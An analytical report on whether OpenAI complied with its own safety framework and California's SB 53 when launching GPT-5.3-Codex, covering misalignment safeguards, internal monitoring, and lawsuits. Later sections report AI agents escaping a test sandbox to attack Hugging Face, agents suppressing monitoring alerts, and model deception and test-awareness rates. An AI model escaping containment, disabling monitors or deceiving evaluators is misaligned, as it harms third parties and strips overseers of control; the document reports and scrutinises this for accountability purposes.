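OpenAI monitored internal use for months, trained the model to respect users' changes, ran it in sandboxes by default and had an outside organisation test it for deception, so the public record does not support the claim that it had no safeguards against misalignment. These measures all resemble examples in Appendix C.2. OpenAI also wrote that it was "accelerating" efforts to align its models' values and to detect and reduce scheming, but it's hard to tell how much of that work applied to GPT-5.3-Codex at launch.

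There is better evidence that the safeguards were insufficient. OpenAI said that its monitoring was insufficient, and it published too little about the other safeguards to show that they compensated. This does not prove that the safeguards were inadequate as a whole, since several modest safeguards can be strong in combination. But the framework requires the Safety Advisory Group to be confident that the safeguards are sufficient before recommending deployment, so critics do not have to prove that they were inadequate.

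OpenAI probably had no Safeguards Report on misalignment either. The safeguards section of the system card publicly summarizes an internal report, but its threat model is about human attackers. OpenAI says there that its cybersecurity work had so far focused mainly on misuse. The remaining risks listed at the end of the section, including false alarms, failures of identity checks and undiscovered jailbreaks, all concern people misusing the model. OpenAI also believed the framework did not require misalignment safeguards for this model, so it had little reason to write a report on them. The internal report was more detailed than the summary and might have included some analysis of misalignment, though it would be strange for OpenAI to leave all of that out of a passage written to explain its position.

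Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic released a 212-page system card for Claude Opus 4.6, with about 50 further pages on the risk of sabotage, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex had 33 pages. Anthropic's publications show that a developer could write publicly about this risk at the time, though length is a poor measure of quality and Codex was a more specialised product.

OpenAI's best reply would be that the missing report is a formality. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the "full testing and governance process", and the Safety Advisory Group was among the experts OpenAI cited on autonomy. If the group accepted the claim that the model could not act alone, OpenAI might have met the standard in substance without writing the report.

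This reply has some force, but OpenAI mentions only whether the model had demonstrated long-range autonomy. The group would have had to answer the harder question of whether every plausible route to severe harm was closed, including any that required little autonomy. A Safeguards Report would have required OpenAI to list those routes and explain what blocked each one. Without that report, the group could have approved the model without considering whether monitoring that OpenAI itself called inadequate left one of those routes open.

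## What California's SB 53 required of OpenAI

SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its published safety policy, which in February 2026 was probably the Preparedness Framework. If that framework required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI lacked adequate ones, OpenAI broke the law, even if it sincerely believed it had complied. It would be much harder to show that OpenAI illegally misdescribed its compliance.

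All of this is untested legal argument. No court ruling on the relevant provisions has turned up, and the closest thing to a published legal opinion on the dispute is a short post on X by Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. *SB 53* (2025), the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, names Encode as one of the bill's three sponsors, so Calvin probably knows the act well but isn't neutral about it.

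### Whom the act covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its strictest duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model and that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a company can't avoid the law by building a new model on top of an old one.

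OpenAI gave no figure for computing power in the system card, so outsiders can't check directly that GPT-5.3-Codex is over the threshold. One could also argue about whether a coding model is "designed for generality of output", as the definition requires. But OpenAI has not publicly raised either objection. It told Nolan that it had complied with SB 53, not that the act did not apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document published in May 2026, names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with the act.

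### The duties and the penalty

SB 53's central duty is to comply with a safety framework as well as publish it. Under section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. Most of the act concerns disclosure and reporting, and law firms introduced it mainly in those terms. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) described its focus as largely transparency and reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarised it as requiring developers to disclose how they manage risk, be more open about how they define and assess catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents.

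The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters, such as setting capability thresholds, using outside assessors and protecting unreleased model weights. Two of them involve internal use: how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally", and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI describes nearly the same danger as this last one next to its disputed rule.

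According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the act requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. It does not specify how good their approach must be. OpenAI could probably have adopted a framework that required no misalignment safeguards for High models without breaking SB 53. But once OpenAI had promised such safeguards in its framework, the act required it to provide them, so the wording of one line in the company's table became a legal question.

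A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets in writing. The summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement in response to opponents' concerns. OpenAI may therefore have told the state more about its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex than it told the public. Sending a summary would not fulfill OpenAI's separate promise in its framework to have safeguards, though the summary might contain useful evidence about them.

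SB 53 also prohibits a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about how it implements or complies with its framework. A broader ban covers such statements about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. Both bans exempt a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies when a company fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or does not comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. Nolan wrote that penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on the severity and duration of a violation. The act mentions severity but not duration, and it does not define a single violation. A court might treat OpenAI's use of GPT-5.3-Codex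 without the required safeguards as one violation, and would probably count any false statements separately.

SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Gallagher argues that the lower cap does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. The maximum fine for one violation is about 0.00014% of that valuation, so a finding that OpenAI had broken the law would probably matter more to the company than the fine.

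### Which document was legally binding in February

The Midas Project's legal claim holds only if the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53. A company may have several safety policies, and breaking a promise in a purely voluntary one would not violate the law's duty to comply.

According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. She describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a central promise of the voluntary policy, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Because the two documents were separate, it could do so without changing the one that the law obliged it to follow.

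On 28 May 2026, sixteen weeks after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under SB 53. No OpenAI statement from February naming its SB 53 framework has been found. Either the Preparedness Framework was the legally binding document at the time, OpenAI had another compliance document that can no longer be found, or it had no framework that met the law.

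The Preparedness Framework was most likely OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53. The Legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily created, used and published frontier AI frameworks, so it evidently had documents of this kind in mind. When OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it said it was publishing the document "today" and did not mention an earlier version. If the Preparedness Framework had been only a voluntary policy, OpenAI could have said so in February in response to the legal accusation. Instead, its spokesperson defended what OpenAI had done under that framework and expressed confidence that the company had complied with SB 53.

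Some evidence suggests that the Preparedness Framework was not OpenAI's SB 53 framework. OpenAI wrote version 2 in April 2025, more than five months before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act, and it doesn't fully match the act's ten items. For instance, it has no section on responding to critical safety incidents, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* does. In May, OpenAI also described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond its legal obligations. But gaps in the document don't show that OpenAI had another one. If OpenAI denied that the Preparedness Framework was its SB 53 framework and could not produce a different document, it would be admitting that it had failed to publish one.

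OpenAI could argue, more modestly, that SB 53 made binding only the parts of the Preparedness Framework needed to satisfy the act, and that the rest stayed voluntary. The act's wording gives this little support, because it penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" without distinguishing between the parts the law required and any extras. Even if a court accepted the distinction, safeguards against a misaligned model in internal use would be hard to class as voluntary, since the act specifically requires the company to explain how it manages that risk.

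OpenAI was therefore more legally exposed in February than Anthropic was, or than OpenAI itself would be after May. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its second tier of risk from cyber offence in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework uses for High capability. But it attaches no particular safeguard to that tier, promising only "appropriate" measures that bring risk down to an acceptable level, and it covers internal use only "in some cases". If OpenAI were accused today of releasing a High cybersecurity model without misalignment safeguards, it could say that the disputed rule is no longer in its legally binding framework. Critics could reply that the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", which might be spread over several documents, and that OpenAI itself wrote that the two frameworks "together" describe its practices. This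 reply is fairly weak, because OpenAI explicitly designated one of the two as its framework under the act.

### How the law's idea of catastrophe differs from OpenAI's

The act and the Preparedness Framework set very different thresholds for harm.

| | Catastrophic risk in SB 53 | Severe harm in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Thousands killed or gravely injured |
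| Money | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, excluding falls in share value | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Event | A single incident | No such limit |
| What the model does | Gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user | No fixed list |

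Two thousand deaths would be 40 times the law's figure, and $200 billion in damage would be 200 times its figure. A cyberattack on a hospital network that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under SB 53 if a model had carried it out without meaningful oversight, but it would fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

A critic could use this gap to argue that OpenAI had no adequate framework for some of the incidents the law covers. The act defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, but OpenAI designed the Preparedness Framework for much larger disasters. Nolan does not report the Midas Project making this argument, and OpenAI has a reasonable answer, because its thresholds are based on what a model can do rather than how many people might die. A model that can automate attacks on well-defended systems is High in cybersecurity whether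 an attack with it would kill 200 people or 20,000, so the same tests and safeguards can address both. The act also lets each company choose its own thresholds. Still, OpenAI adopted the law's figures in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and explained there that the Preparedness Framework might define catastrophic risk differently.

The difference in scale does not exempt OpenAI from the disputed rule. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its framework, including any rule written for disasters even worse than those the act covers.

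The last row of the table matters more to the dispute. Under SB 53, a cyberattack can count as catastrophic only if the model is working largely unsupervised, so an attack that a person closely directs doesn't qualify, even if the person uses a frontier model throughout. The law also explicitly lists a model evading its developer's control. Most of the safeguards that OpenAI described for GPT-5.3-Codex were against people who might misuse it for hacking, and its system card gave only a few paragraphs to misalignment safeguards. Yet the misalignment safeguards are more relevant than customer monitoring to the main risks from this model that the law covers.

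OpenAI could find some support for its position in the same definition, because the California Legislature treated the absence of human oversight as part of what makes a cyberattack catastrophic. That resembles OpenAI's focus on long-range autonomy. However, the item about evading control has no such condition. A model could escape its developer's control through a short series of actions, and the risk would still meet the definition if the likely consequences were bad enough.

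### Failing to comply with the framework

If the unconditional reading is right, OpenAI needed misalignment safeguards that met its High standard once it used GPT-5.3-Codex internally on a large scale. Its admission that its monitoring was inadequate and the apparent lack of a Safeguards Report on misalignment are strong evidence of a breach. They do not quite prove one, because OpenAI might have internal evidence that its other safeguards were good enough.

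In a lawsuit, the Attorney General would ordinarily have to prove that OpenAI had failed to comply, which is harder than pointing out that OpenAI never showed that it had complied. The easiest failure to prove might be the lack of a Safeguards Report about misalignment, because an investigator could find out whether OpenAI wrote one by asking for it. Experts could disagree about whether a mixture of sandboxes, training and delayed monitoring was good enough, since that is a technical judgment.

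The conditional reading would make a breach much harder to establish. The Attorney General would first have to show that the model had long-range autonomy, and the public evidence suggests that it probably didn't, at least in the sense of being able to run a catastrophic cyber campaign alone. A court might also decide that the requirement begins only when OpenAI finds such autonomy, in which case the weakness of OpenAI's tests would protect the company.

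On its face, SB 53 would still put a developer in breach if it failed to follow its own framework because of an honest misreading. The act's good-faith exception applies only to statements, and the act does not mention knowledge or intent in connection with a failure to comply. Sincerity might reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

OpenAI's best legal argument may be that it would be unfair to punish it for breaking an unclear rule. Courts are often reluctant to do that, and Stein-Perlman, an outside reader, found this rule unclear long before the dispute. But that principle usually protects people from vague rules that the government wrote. OpenAI wrote this rule itself, could have made it clearer at any time and now benefits from its vagueness.

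Contract law offers an argument for the unconditional reading, because courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it. However, a safety framework is not a contract with the public, and a California court might refuse to extend the principle to it. The act also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. This instruction applies to the act and not to a company's framework, but a judge might see little purpose in a duty to comply if the company could decide afterwards what it had promised.

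SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so nothing OpenAI did before then could violate it. The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. But the duty to comply with the framework does not depend on that definition, and the disputed rule is about internal use. Any violation could therefore have begun in January, before OpenAI released the model, if staff were already using it widely by then. OpenAI has not said when wide internal use began.

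### Misdescribing compliance

Making misleading statements would be a separate violation from failing to comply with the framework, and OpenAI could commit either without the other. The table shows how both possible violations depend on the disputed wording.

| Possible violation | If the unconditional reading is right | If the conditional reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to comply with the framework | Likely, unless OpenAI's safeguards met the High standard; good faith is no clear defence | Unlikely, unless the model had long-range autonomy |
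| Misdescribing compliance | Possible, but OpenAI can argue that its statements were sincere and reasonable | Unlikely, because OpenAI's account of the rule would be correct |

Several of OpenAI's statements could be misleading on the unconditional reading. In the introduction to the system card, OpenAI wrote that it was activating the safeguards associated with High cybersecurity capability. Someone who read only the introduction could easily conclude that every required safeguard was in place. Later in the card, OpenAI called those safeguards "a necessary precaution". It also reported that the Safety Advisory Group had found them sufficient to minimise "the associated risks". That statement is too broad if the associated risks include a model that disables OpenAI's monitoring, because the published analysis was about human attackers.

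This objection applies less to the launch announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used the announcement to promise its "most comprehensive cybersecurity safety stack to date" and list the main measures. These are all primarily safeguards against misuse, and OpenAI did not claim that the list included anything more.

OpenAI's strongest defence is that the same system card disclosed the missing information, namely the company's interpretation of the rule, its lack of robust tests for autonomy and the inadequacy of its internal monitoring. Gallagher says these disclosures were on page 29, so a hurried reader might have missed them. But it would be difficult to show that OpenAI had misled regulators or specialists about facts it had told them.

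OpenAI's statement that it was "confident" of its compliance with SB 53 is even harder to fault. It expresses an opinion that had at least some textual support. The exception requires more than sincerity, so a court would have to ask whether OpenAI's confidence was reasonable when it had just called the relevant wording ambiguous. It probably was, if OpenAI's leaders knew what they had meant by the rule and had good reason to think the model lacked autonomy.

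The spokesperson's claim about autonomy is a little easier to challenge, because it went further than the system card. The spokesperson said internal experts had "confirmed" that the model lacked long-range autonomy. "Confirmed" is a strong word for a judgment about something OpenAI couldn't robustly test, though the spokesperson did say what the judgment was based on.

OpenAI's statements about its own past might be the riskiest, because an investigator could check them against internal records. It wrote that the conditional reading was its "intended meaning" and that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. If drafts of the framework, or plans for launching a High cybersecurity model, showed that staff had understood the rule to apply regardless of autonomy, both statements could be false and the good-faith exception would probably not apply. There is no public evidence that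 such records exist. It is a little surprising that OpenAI has not published any records supporting its account, since they would considerably strengthen its defence.

The broader ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would matter even if the Preparedness Framework was not OpenAI's SB 53 framework, because the ban covers a developer's claims about managing such risk, whatever document they concern. OpenAI could defeat the charge of failing to comply by showing that its SB 53 framework was a different document, and still have to defend its statements about GPT-5.3-Codex.

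### Whether OpenAI's note changed the rule

SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework, but within 30 days of a material modification it must publish the new version and a justification. The act doesn't define "material", but adding a condition that exempts a class of models from required safeguards would surely qualify.

Under the law, OpenAI could therefore easily have avoided the alleged breach by revising its framework before the launch. It could have added the words "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the table, published the revised framework and explained the change. The act would have allowed it to publish the new text after the release, as long as it did so within 30 days of the change. Calvin made a similar point when he faulted OpenAI for not updating its plan "before the release".

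OpenAI presented its note in the system card as an explanation of an unchanged rule. If it was, SB 53's rule on modifications does not apply. The best argument for OpenAI is that the narrower rule can be inferred from the existing text, as Stein-Perlman had noticed. The note also did not overturn any established practice, because OpenAI had never before treated a model as High in cybersecurity.

But a note that makes an apparently required safeguard optional has the same practical effect as an amendment. If the unconditional reading is correct, OpenAI changed the rule, whatever it called the note. Whether the note was an interpretation or an amendment therefore depends on the dispute over the wording. SB 53 does not give a developer's own interpretation any special authority, and it would make little sense to infer such authority, because a company could then avoid the rule on modifications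 by describing every change as a clarification.

OpenAI's procedure for amending the Preparedness Framework, which includes a review by the Safety Advisory Group, supports a more formal approach. For Research Categories such as long-range autonomy, the framework describes periodic reviews, after which the group considers whether to recommend changes to OpenAI's practices or to the framework. The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must then publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not invoke this provision for GPT-5.3-Codex.

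The framework's only provision about ambiguity gives the Safety Advisory Group the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. Deciding that is different from deciding what a requirement means for a model that OpenAI has already agreed is covered, although OpenAI might argue that the group should be able to resolve other ambiguities too. OpenAI did not write in its note that the group had approved its interpretation, and the spokesperson told Nolan only that the group had confirmed the lack of autonomy.

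If a court treated the note as an amendment, OpenAI would have complied with part of the law's rule on modifications, since it published the change immediately. It also gave a reason of sorts, that the old wording did not express what it had meant. But a reader would want a justification to explain why models without long-range autonomy can safely do without the safeguards, and this one does not. OpenAI would also have had to publish the modified framework itself, by 7 March if the change took effect on the day of the release. No revised version from that period has turned up.

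Nothing in SB 53 suggests that a developer can change its framework retroactively. Even if OpenAI had properly published an amendment, large-scale internal use before 5 February would still have had to comply with the old wording.

### How much warning OpenAI had

OpenAI had at least eight weeks to clarify the rule before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In November 2025, it forecast continued rapid growth in capability. On 10 December, 57 days before the release, it announced that it was planning as though each new model might reach the High capability level.

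OpenAI also used the time to prepare. It described its cybersecurity safeguards as the product of an "intensive, months-long" effort across the company. Testers it hired were already attacking the customer monitor in December, and it had begun monitoring internal use in about September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53.

The Preparedness Framework's table lists the requirement for misalignment safeguards immediately after the one for misuse safeguards, so people who spent months preparing to meet the misuse requirement must have seen both. This makes it harder to believe that the wording surprised OpenAI. But people who know what they meant by a sentence often fail to notice that others could read it differently. If OpenAI's staff had always thought of the misalignment requirement as a rule for autonomous models, they might have paid little attention to it while preparing to launch a model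 they did not consider autonomous.

The Attorney General could show a failure to comply without proving that OpenAI had advance notice. The notice could affect the penalty, though, because a breach that a company had months to avoid looks more serious than one that follows an unexpected test result. It also weakens any argument that OpenAI had no time to amend its framework. However, the law's annual review would not have forced OpenAI to act sooner, since SB 53 had been in force for only five weeks.

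OpenAI can fairly say that it was open about what it had done. It published the note on the day of the release, in the document where specialists were most likely to look, and admitted weaknesses that outsiders could hardly have discovered. Without those admissions, the Midas Project would have had far less evidence. This openness counts in OpenAI's favour under a law that the Assembly committee described as a "light-touch" measure focused on transparency, but the act also requires compliance.

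In the note, OpenAI promised clearer wording and said it would make internal deployment a "core focus" of future updates to the Preparedness Framework, but it did not set a date. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published almost four months later, does not contain the term "long-range autonomy" or a clearer version of the disputed rule.

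## Who decides whether OpenAI complied, and what has happened since

Nobody with the power to decide has publicly ruled on whether OpenAI complied with its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI judged its own compliance in February 2026 and found nothing wrong. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, whose office alone can sue under SB 53, sued OpenAI in November, but over later incidents and under other laws. News coverage up to December 2026 contains no report of an investigation, finding or settlement specifically about GPT-5.3-Codex.

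### How OpenAI can judge itself

The Safety Advisory Group is badly placed to review the dispute because OpenAI cites the group's own judgment as evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI's leadership had that judgment when it approved the release, so to find a breach, it would have to rule against its own decision.

The Safety and Security Committee can review the leadership's decisions but is further removed from this one. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above the company. California also has an interest in the committee's work. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays POLITICO's reporting, describes a binding agreement that Bonta signed when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Among other things, the agreement required an internal committee to review the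 safety and security of each model.

If the committee reviewed GPT-5.3-Codex, its records should show whether the directors knew that OpenAI probably had no Safeguards Report on misalignment. No account of such a review has turned up. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned the Safety Advisory Group in February, but not the committee.

The Preparedness Framework also lets any employee report a suspected violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate and to take proportionate action if it confirms one. This procedure is the closest thing in the framework to a ruling on compliance, but an outside group such as the Midas Project can't start it, and OpenAI does not promise to publish the result. There is no public sign that anyone has used it over GPT-5.3-Codex.

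In its newer compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to draft and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not adhered to the European Union's Code of Practice. It makes no similar promise for California's SB 53.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

In February, the Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Seven months later, Bonta announced a formal investigation into an attack that OpenAI's models carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July.

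His office then served a subpoena. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models. That description could include the February release, though the office did not mention it.

Bonta sued on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over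 Alleged Safety Failures*, the state's first claim concerns misleading statements about safety and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

In one allegation close to the Midas Project's, the state claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept running tests despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. But the state uses this to argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. A court could accept that argument without deciding whether High cybersecurity capability alone required misalignment safeguards.

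In February, OpenAI admitted that its internal monitoring was inadequate. That admission makes it harder to argue that the company hid the weakness, but it would also help the state show that OpenAI knew about the problem five months before the attack.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants, 200 violations would add up to $1 million, the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. The state also wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those remedies could affect OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine.

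The lawsuit might also bring out documents that bear on the February dispute, such as drafts of the framework or the full Safeguards Report for GPT-5.3-Codex, if the court considers them relevant. The state complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state also says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents.

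OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. The complaint about being singled out is fair, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI broke its own policies.

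Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, brought a separate case the week before. Private groups can't sue under SB 53, so these four also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Platkin LLP, 2026) argues that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX have no reliable way to control their AI systems. The groups could win without a court interpreting the Preparedness Framework.

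### The clarification OpenAI promised

No clearer version of the disputed rule had been found by December 2026, so the note in the February system card is still OpenAI's fullest public statement of the conditional reading.

In March, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking repeated February's warning about a misaligned model with long-range autonomy "in conjunction with" hacking skills. OpenAI said it did not yet have evidence that the new model had either the necessary autonomy or a propensity for such misalignment. But it left out the February note's admission that the framework was ambiguous, and did not say whether the framework required misalignment safeguards for the model. OpenAI also wrote that its cybersecurity threat model had not changed since GPT-5.3-Codex, so the new Safeguards Report was presumably about human attackers again.

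The evidence about autonomy had changed considerably in that month. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved five of the 11 multi-stage operations in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. The newer model was still very unreliable, with an average success rate of only 11%, but Irregular took this as a sign that it was better at planning long operations, choosing between courses of action and recovering from mistakes. Even so, OpenAI did not mention the result in its passage on misalignment, where it again cited Terminal-Bench.

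OpenAI had better evidence about GPT-5.4 Thinking's propensities. Apollo Research found that the model deceived about 1% of the time when it was not nudged to do so. Across its tests, Apollo saw no attempt by the model to disable oversight, escape or protect its goals from its developers. But the model also showed awareness of being tested more often than earlier models did (21.3%), which makes its good behaviour in tests somewhat less reassuring.

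In May, OpenAI could have restated the rule in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It created a three-tier scale for loss of control instead:

- **Tier 1:** the model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of human experts and deceives people only in narrow situations that strongly prompt it to.
- **Tier 2:** the model matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning.
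- **Tier 3:** the model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can hide its evasion of human control.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for risks related to self-improvement, and doesn't tie specific safeguards to any of them. The scale also measures autonomy and deception together, while the disputed rule starts from hacking skill. On the public evidence, GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have been in Tier 1 for loss of control, even though OpenAI's precautionary High rating corresponds to Tier 2 for cyber offence. The new document therefore doesn't show which reading of the old rule was right.

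The *Frontier Governance Framework* endorses the caution OpenAI showed over cybersecurity in February. It says OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. It does not say whether OpenAI would do the same for loss of control.

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. Its pre-deployment tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the lessons to build new tests. The model was not GPT-5.3-Codex, but the episode shows why a company should be wary of relying on proxy tests before using a model internally.

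On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. The next day, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. That version might contain the promised clarification, but there is no sign that OpenAI has published it.

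Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* reported a new complaint from the Midas Project in September, that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of the same Fortune report, says the group had by then accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. The assessments the group said were missing were for a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, while the newer document explained how its practices met legal requirements.

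The September complaint is easier to check than the February one because OpenAI has said which document is its legal framework, and anyone can look for the tiers in a system card. But OpenAI promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It also promised to publish "details" of its assessments, which need not include the tiers. The wording might again allow OpenAI to argue that it complied.

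### How the Hugging Face attack revived the complaint

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

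Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued to Nolan that after the attack OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy in its defence, as it had in February, because a model had now operated independently for so long.

In the statement Nolan quotes, OpenAI did not address Johnston's argument. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Johnston's argument also had less legal force than it would have had in February, because by July OpenAI had named a different document as its framework under SB 53. Nolan described the Preparedness Framework that month as a voluntary commitment.

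The attack also exposed a gap in the law. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, explains that large developers have 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", but that the term covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion may be narrower than that. The act exempts a model's deception of its developer during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing for hacking.

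The gap concerns the duty to report incidents. SB 53's separate duty to follow a published framework has no such exclusion, so the law could still apply to GPT-5.3-Codex even though it did not require the attack to be reported.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it a strong law but thought there was more work to do. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, that OpenAI had asked the state to toughen the law, which the company had once opposed.

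### What later models can show about GPT-5.3-Codex

The attack is weak evidence about what GPT-5.3-Codex could do because the agents ran on newer models, including one that OpenAI had not released. Hundreds of agents also worked together, without the usual filters. CyScenarioBench scores rose sharply within a month of the February launch, so OpenAI's models may not have had in February an ability they had in July.

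The later incidents are more useful as evidence about the danger the disputed rule was meant to address. According to the Associated Press, Bonta noted in the lawsuit that OpenAI had reported in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI had described almost exactly this danger in the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The incidents therefore support the case for having misalignment safeguards before anyone has confirmed that a model can act alone, but they do not show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous without those safeguards.

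They also cast some doubt on OpenAI's oversight. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. If so, OpenAI's monitoring is less likely to have been strong five months earlier. But the February monitoring covered employees' ordinary use of Codex, while the attack began in a research test, so weak monitoring of the test wouldn't prove that the February monitoring was also weak.

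Testing GPT-5.3-Codex again would be much more informative. OpenAI could run it on the tests it built after its long-running model failed in internal use, or in a secure copy of the environment that the newer models escaped. No such results have turned up.

New tests would not necessarily settle whether OpenAI complied. Suppose they showed that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy all along. If the rule depends on what a model can actually do, OpenAI would have been in breach without knowing it, even on its own conditional reading. If the rule applies only once OpenAI has found autonomy, the later finding would not put the release in breach on that reading. If the tests instead showed that the model lacked autonomy, OpenAI would have complied on the conditional reading. On the unconditional reading, the results would show that the model was safer than critics feared, but they would not make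 up for the Safeguards Report that was missing in February.

### Who should write and check the rules

The Midas Project sees the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute as an example of what happens when companies write their own safety rules and judge their own compliance. In the group's article on safety commitments, Gallagher writes that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a company releases a model. She identifies three gaps in the law: the minimum standards for a safety framework are weak or vague, no independent party verifies that a company followed its framework, and little stops a company from weakening its promises when they become inconvenient.

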